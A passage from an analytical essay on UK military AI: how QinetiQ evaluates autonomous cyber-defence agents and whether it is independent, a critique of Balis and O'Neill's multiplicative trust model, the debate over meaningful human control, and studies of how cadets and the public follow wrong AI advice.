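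Nyberg and colleagues compared the trained agents with hand-written rules and with five people experienced in analysing logs. The rules stopped the attacker but disrupted a lot of legitimate work, because they acted on every alert. One of the trained agents consistently did better than the rules. The people did best overall, largely because they handled false alarms better. Five people is a small sample, and the result covers only one network. Still, a buyer can learn from it whether the agent is better than the defenders it might replace, which QinetiQ's four comparisons cannot show.

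A test also has to be hard enough to show which agents are better. According to Frazer-Nash, ADSP gave the task to an agent built on GPT-4, a general-purpose language model not specifically trained for it, and the agent won 100% of the time in PrimAITE and 90% in another simulator. A test that an untrained agent always wins cannot be used to rank trained agents, though this scenario may have been easier than the one QinetiQ used.

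### Was QinetiQ an independent evaluator?

QinetiQ describes itself as the "independent" evaluator of the demonstration agents. Other firms trained the agents, so it was independent in one important respect. But QinetiQ also led the design of PrimAITE, developed PalisAIDE and supplied the evaluation tools. If an agent does well in PrimAITE and badly in PalisAIDE, the fault could lie with the agent or with the simulator, so QinetiQ would be judging its own product as well as another firm's.

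There are good reasons to combine the roles. The people who built a simulator know what it leaves out, and can add a measurement or fix a fault quickly. QinetiQ's team reported that its early evaluations led to large improvements in speed. Qualified staff are also scarce, as the ministry's organisations have found, so a completely separate team might be less competent. PrimAITE is also open source, so outsiders can inspect it. Decision Lab made significant changes to it during its own project, including a less predictable attacker.

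One argument against having the simulator's builders also evaluate the agents is that they carry their assumptions into the evaluation. If QinetiQ's engineers did not think of a type of attack when they built the simulator, they may also miss it when they choose the tests. In the Demonstration Agent project, the developers also received the evaluation results so that they could improve the agents. This is useful during development, but an agent that improves on familiar scenarios may have learned to handle only those scenarios. A final evaluation therefore needs scenarios that the developers have not seen.

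Most of the public evidence also comes from participants in the research. Short, whose paper reported the partial success in transferring an agent, was the technical lead for PrimAITE. He also co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence* (2024) with staff from Dstl and the firms that developed agents. This is normal in a research programme and doesn't suggest that anyone misreported a result, but it makes an outside check more valuable than another paper by the same group.

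The conflict of interest is sharper when QinetiQ makes the autonomous system itself. On its *Robotics* page, QinetiQ writes that it has been "designing, testing, and assuring its own autonomy" for over a decade. Every developer should test its own product, and finding faults early is much cheaper than finding them in service. But QinetiQ could lose a sale if its own system failed a final test, a risk it did not face when testing agents that other firms had trained. The ministry still decides whether to accept a system, but its decision cannot be more independent than the evidence it relies on.

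As a practical compromise, QinetiQ could run most of the tests while another organisation sets the pass marks in advance, writes some hidden scenarios and repeats a sample of the tests. This should be fairly easy for cyber agents, since anyone can download PrimAITE. It would be harder for aircraft, because QinetiQ runs so many of the ministry's ranges under the Long Term Partnering Agreement, but still possible, since Project Zeus took place at a range that another company manages.

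## Trust in AI and the human role in command

Good test results do little for safety if the people who use a system ignore them. Operators may overrule a machine when it is right, or obey it when it is wrong. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that answer under extreme stress. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov also doubted a machine, which had reported five incoming American missiles. He waited instead of passing the report on, and the alarm turned out to be false (Balis and O'Neill, 2022, *Trust in AI*). Telling operators to trust machines more would have helped aboard the Vincennes but might have been catastrophic in Petrov's case.

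*Trust in AI* is the longer of two QinetiQ papers on the subject. Christina Balis, a QinetiQ director responsible for training, wrote it with Paul O'Neill of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. QinetiQ (2022) released it on 23 June, a week after the government published its Defence AI Strategy. It builds on *The Trust Factor*, a collection of essays by Balis, Pascual and colleagues (2021). Most of the essays are about human teams and training contracts, but one, by the human factors specialist Caren Soper, is about autonomous systems.

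Balis and O'Neill drew on published literature and conversations with 22 people, including military officers, academics and executives of companies that sell AI to armed forces. They ran no experiments, so their paper offers ideas about trust but doesn't show that they work. They recommend more training, simulation and experimentation, all of which QinetiQ sells. The advice may still be right, but it needs evidence from other sources.

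### Trust and trustworthiness

People usually trust someone they believe to be both competent and well-meaning. Software has no goodwill to judge, so some scholars object to using the word "trust" for it. Balis and O'Neill still use the word, but they define trusting an AI system as having positive expectations of its behaviour, regardless of any intentions it might have.

A user's trust in a system is distinct from the system's trustworthiness, which depends on whether it performs well enough to justify the user's expectations. A crew can trust a missile warning system too little, by switching it off when it is reliable, or too much, by obeying it when it is unreliable. In *The Trust Factor*, QinetiQ psychologist Simon Bowyer describes over-trusting a renowned collaborator he had never worked with before. He relied on their reputation, then learned shortly before the deadline that a junior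 colleague had done much of the work, and done it badly.

Soper's essay is mainly about how to raise trust. This was a reasonable concern at the time, since King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) described the armed forces' trust in such systems as underdeveloped. Soper wants an autonomous system to show its reasoning, explain its errors, report its progress and leave the operator some control. She also wants it to seem more human, with a name, a gender, good manners and a human voice, perhaps in the user's own accent. In her view, a system intended for lethal action should look "menacing and sinister". QinetiQ's *The future of teams*, a summary of the essay, cites trials with uncrewed vehicles as evidence that these features raise trust. Neither the essay nor the summary gives the number of participants or any scores.

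An explanation of an error can teach an operator when not to rely on the system. Designers who add a familiar accent change the operator's opinion of the system without giving that information or changing the system itself. If the accent raises trust in a good system, it will presumably raise trust in a bad one too.

Soper warns that users may over-trust a system that has proved reliable, stop following the situation, and be unable to step in when it fails. QinetiQ's March 2022 article *The role of trust in teaming humans and machines* repeats the warning and calls the problem "blind faith". One possible remedy is adaptable autonomy, in which the operator decides when to hand a task to the machine and when to take it back. In adaptive autonomy, the system makes the switch automatically. Operators in QinetiQ's experiments preferred to control the switch themselves and reported more trust when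 they did. It would be more useful to know whether they switched at the right moments.

### The five trust points

Balis and O'Neill identify five "trust points", where people have to decide how much trust is appropriate.

| Trust point | What people have to trust | Military example |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | The decision to use AI for this purpose | An ally may refuse to join an operation in which AI helps to choose targets |
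| Data | The information that goes in | An enemy may plant false reports to mislead the software |
| Process | How the system, and the people around it, turn data into results | French parachute regiments lost confidence when machines began to pack their parachutes |
| Output | The result | Staff can check a map of their own units, but not an estimate of what the enemy intends |
| Organisation | The ability of the wider headquarters to use AI well | In a 2021 exercise with AI decision aids, a British headquarters set up for high-intensity warfare had to reorganise to work with other agencies |

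The parachute machine shows how trust and trustworthiness can differ, although it did not use AI. To restore confidence in the machine, the French Army made its supervisor jump with a parachute chosen at random from those it had packed. The random choice gave the supervisor a strong reason to check them all. But the jump was weak evidence that the machine was reliable, because if it had packed one parachute in 100 badly, the supervisor would still have had a 99% chance of a good one.

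Balis and O'Neill call this transitive trust, because it passes from a person to a machine. They think it also explains the high confidence in the simple decision aids that UK defence was using in 2022. The few people who used these aids had often developed the software or knew the people who had. Balis and O'Neill expect this source of trust to weaken as AI reaches people who have never met its developers. Those users will need test evidence they can understand.

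### Multiplying trust

According to Balis and O'Neill, overall trust is the product of trust at each point, so it is zero if trust at any point is zero. Small doubts also compound. If a headquarters scored its trust at each of five points as 0.9 out of 1, its overall trust would be 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

The zero is the most convincing part of the rule, because better data will not make up for an ally forbidding a system's use. The rest is harder to defend because Balis and O'Neill provide no scale, and the choice of scale can change which system ranks higher. Suppose two systems differ only in data and output. On a scale of 1 to 5, system A scores 2 for each, while system B scores 5 and 1. A gets 2 × 2 = 4 and B gets 5 × 1 = 5, so B ranks higher. If the headquarters numbers the same answers from 0 to 4, A gets 1 × 1 = 1 and B gets 4 × 0 = 0, so A ranks higher.

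A commander who suspects the data will suspect the output for the same reason, so multiplying the scores counts the same doubt twice. Multiplication would make sense if the scores were the probabilities that five independent components would work.

A bigger problem is that more trust always raises the product, even when the trust is unwarranted. Suppose an intelligence team trusts its data at only 0.4, because much of it comes from poor sources, and scores each of the other points at 0.9. A persuasive briefing that raised trust in the data to 0.9 would more than double the total, from about 0.26 to 0.59, although the data would be no better and the team would be less likely to check it.

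This fits badly with what Balis and O'Neill write elsewhere. They warn that people tend to accept expert opinion, including a machine's, and that both too much trust and too little can be dangerous. They want an appropriate level of trust, but multiplying five scores together cannot identify that level. A better measure would compare trust at each point with evidence of performance and count a gap in either direction as a fault. Their proposal for "continuing trustworthiness", modelled on the rules that keep aircraft airworthy, is more promising. It would require evidence about the system throughout its life, much as JSP 936 does.

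### The dispute over meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, but it generally means that people should have real influence over what a military AI system does, not just a nominal role. Armed forces have often promised it in response to worries about AI. Balis and O'Neill call this promise "no longer an adequate response".

One of their reasons is speed. Missile defences already detect and destroy incoming missiles without human intervention, and cyber defence can also require a faster response than people can manage. If one side uses AI to speed up its decisions, the other will feel pressure to do the same. A British armoured brigade that tried automating its intelligence work on a deployment completed parts of its planning ten times faster. Balis and O'Neill expect that people will eventually be unable to keep up and will only monitor decisions.

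They also argue that AI influences decisions well before anyone approves them. If software has collected, filtered and interpreted the intelligence behind a strike, the officer who authorises it may have little more control than one who lets a machine decide. The officer cannot object that a report was left out if they do not know it exists. Adding a supervisor does not always prevent accidents either. After an American Patriot missile shot down a friendly aircraft, people took back part of the decision process, but a Patriot still shot down another friendly aircraft.

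These are good reasons not to depend on a person approving each action at the last moment, but they are weaker reasons to give up on control, because people can also exercise it in advance by deciding where a missile defence system may operate and what it may shoot at. Balis and O'Neill themselves accept that human oversight may sometimes be the only protection against a biased or inscrutable system. McFarland's *Reconciling Trust and Control* treats trust and control as approaches that may or may not be compatible. They can be compatible in missile defence, because operators have reason to leave the system alone while it stays within limits that people have set and tested.

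The UK Ministry of Defence took a similar view in the same month. Its *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or limits set beforehand. In the ministry's example, a ship under attack from hypersonic weapons may need defences that open fire faster than a person could react. In November 2024 the ministry wrote in the cover note to JSP 936 that its policy was grounded in "the importance of meaningful human control", exercised through context-appropriate human involvement. The ministry still uses the phrase "meaningful human control", but in a sense that allows for much of what Balis and O'Neill say about speed.

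Balis and O'Neill differ more clearly from the ministry on responsibility. They expect people and AI systems to share more of the responsibilities of command, and suggest that advanced AI may deserve consideration as a genuine team member with rights and duties. The ministry's principles require that a system's effects on people be assessed throughout its life, that staff understand the systems they work with, and that humans always be responsible for the systems' ethical use. The ministry's position is more practical. If an AI system puts a hospital on a target list, an investigator can ask who approved the software, who set its limits and who accepted the list. Assigning a duty to the software would not help answer these questions, and might give those people an excuse.

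Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argues that nobody should trust AI, because trust is a relationship between peers and AI is a set of software techniques. Bryson says people should instead find out how likely a system is to perform its task, keep records of how they built and tested it, and hold its makers or operators to account for any damage. Bryson points out that after each fatal accident with a driverless car, the public learned within a week what the car had detected and why it had acted as it did.

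This dispute is partly about the meaning of "trust", and a definition that leaves out motives avoids some of it. Bryson is right to shift attention from the user's feelings to test evidence and accountable people. But an officer with a few seconds to judge a target cannot wait for an investigation. Even if the officer knows that the system is wrong 5% of the time, they still have to decide whether it is wrong in this case.

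### How military users respond to advice from AI

Whether human control is meaningful depends partly on how well people can judge a machine's advice. Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches what a system can do. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which human oversight of algorithms often became a formality. Reliable automation can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people over-relied more on consistently accurate automation than on automation whose accuracy varied.

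Kahn and colleagues also ran the most relevant military experiment. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw advice that was said to come from an AI system or a human analyst and was sometimes wrong, and they could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated members of the public in nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

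The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from over-trust did not reduce under-trust.

The rejection figures probably overstate under-trust. Kahn and colleagues say they included only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. But their total of 516 trials for the cadets is close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice, which is about 524 (236 cadets, five trials each, with an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions). If they included all of these, many cadets who "rejected" correct advice had already given the right answer and so had no reason to change it. The finding on over-trust is sounder. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers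 estimated that 8.3% of the cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's followed the advice when it was wrong.

The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still undergoing tests. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials with the first description and 4.6% with the second, while the public made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration. But they had made the advice right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate. The cadets could not have known this, so it was sensible to prefer those advisers. The result matters to QinetiQ, which sells testing, because it also means that an inflated claim about testing could lead officers to rely on a bad system.

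The experiment is evidence against the idea that military users will simply obey machines. It does not show that military training made the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI than the public, took part three years later and were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice rounds against the public's 52%. They were also students answering a survey, and officers in combat may behave differently.

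It also does not address Balis and O'Neill's point about filtered information, because the cadets could see the aircraft for themselves. Users of the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to find targets, may not be able to do the same. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Twenty people can hardly recheck everything the software selects, let alone search for what it leaves out. US forces have since reportedly used Maven extensively in the war against Iran. Kahn and colleagues add that commanders could order staff to trust AI more than its accuracy warrants, in which case individuals' own well-calibrated trust would offer little protection.

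Civilian experiments suggest that how a system presents its advice also matters. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers helped them when the model was right but did not meaningfully help when it was wrong. This pattern did not appear when people worked on parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers. Over-trust is not always the main problem, however. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from AI help, while the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer.

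An evaluator could measure the value of human control by planting errors in an exercise, then counting the errors that operators miss and the correct answers they wrongly override. Suppose an AI system is wrong 10% of the time, and its operators catch 60% of the errors but replace 5% of its correct answers with wrong ones. The final error rate is 0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 8.5%, slightly better than the system alone. If the same operators supervise a system that is wrong only 5% of the time, the final rate is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 6.8%, which is worse than the system alone. The evaluator would also have to look at which errors the operators caught, because some are much more serious than others. There may be legal and moral reasons to keep a person in charge in either case, but the ministry should not count that person as a safeguard until someone has tested how well they do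 the job.
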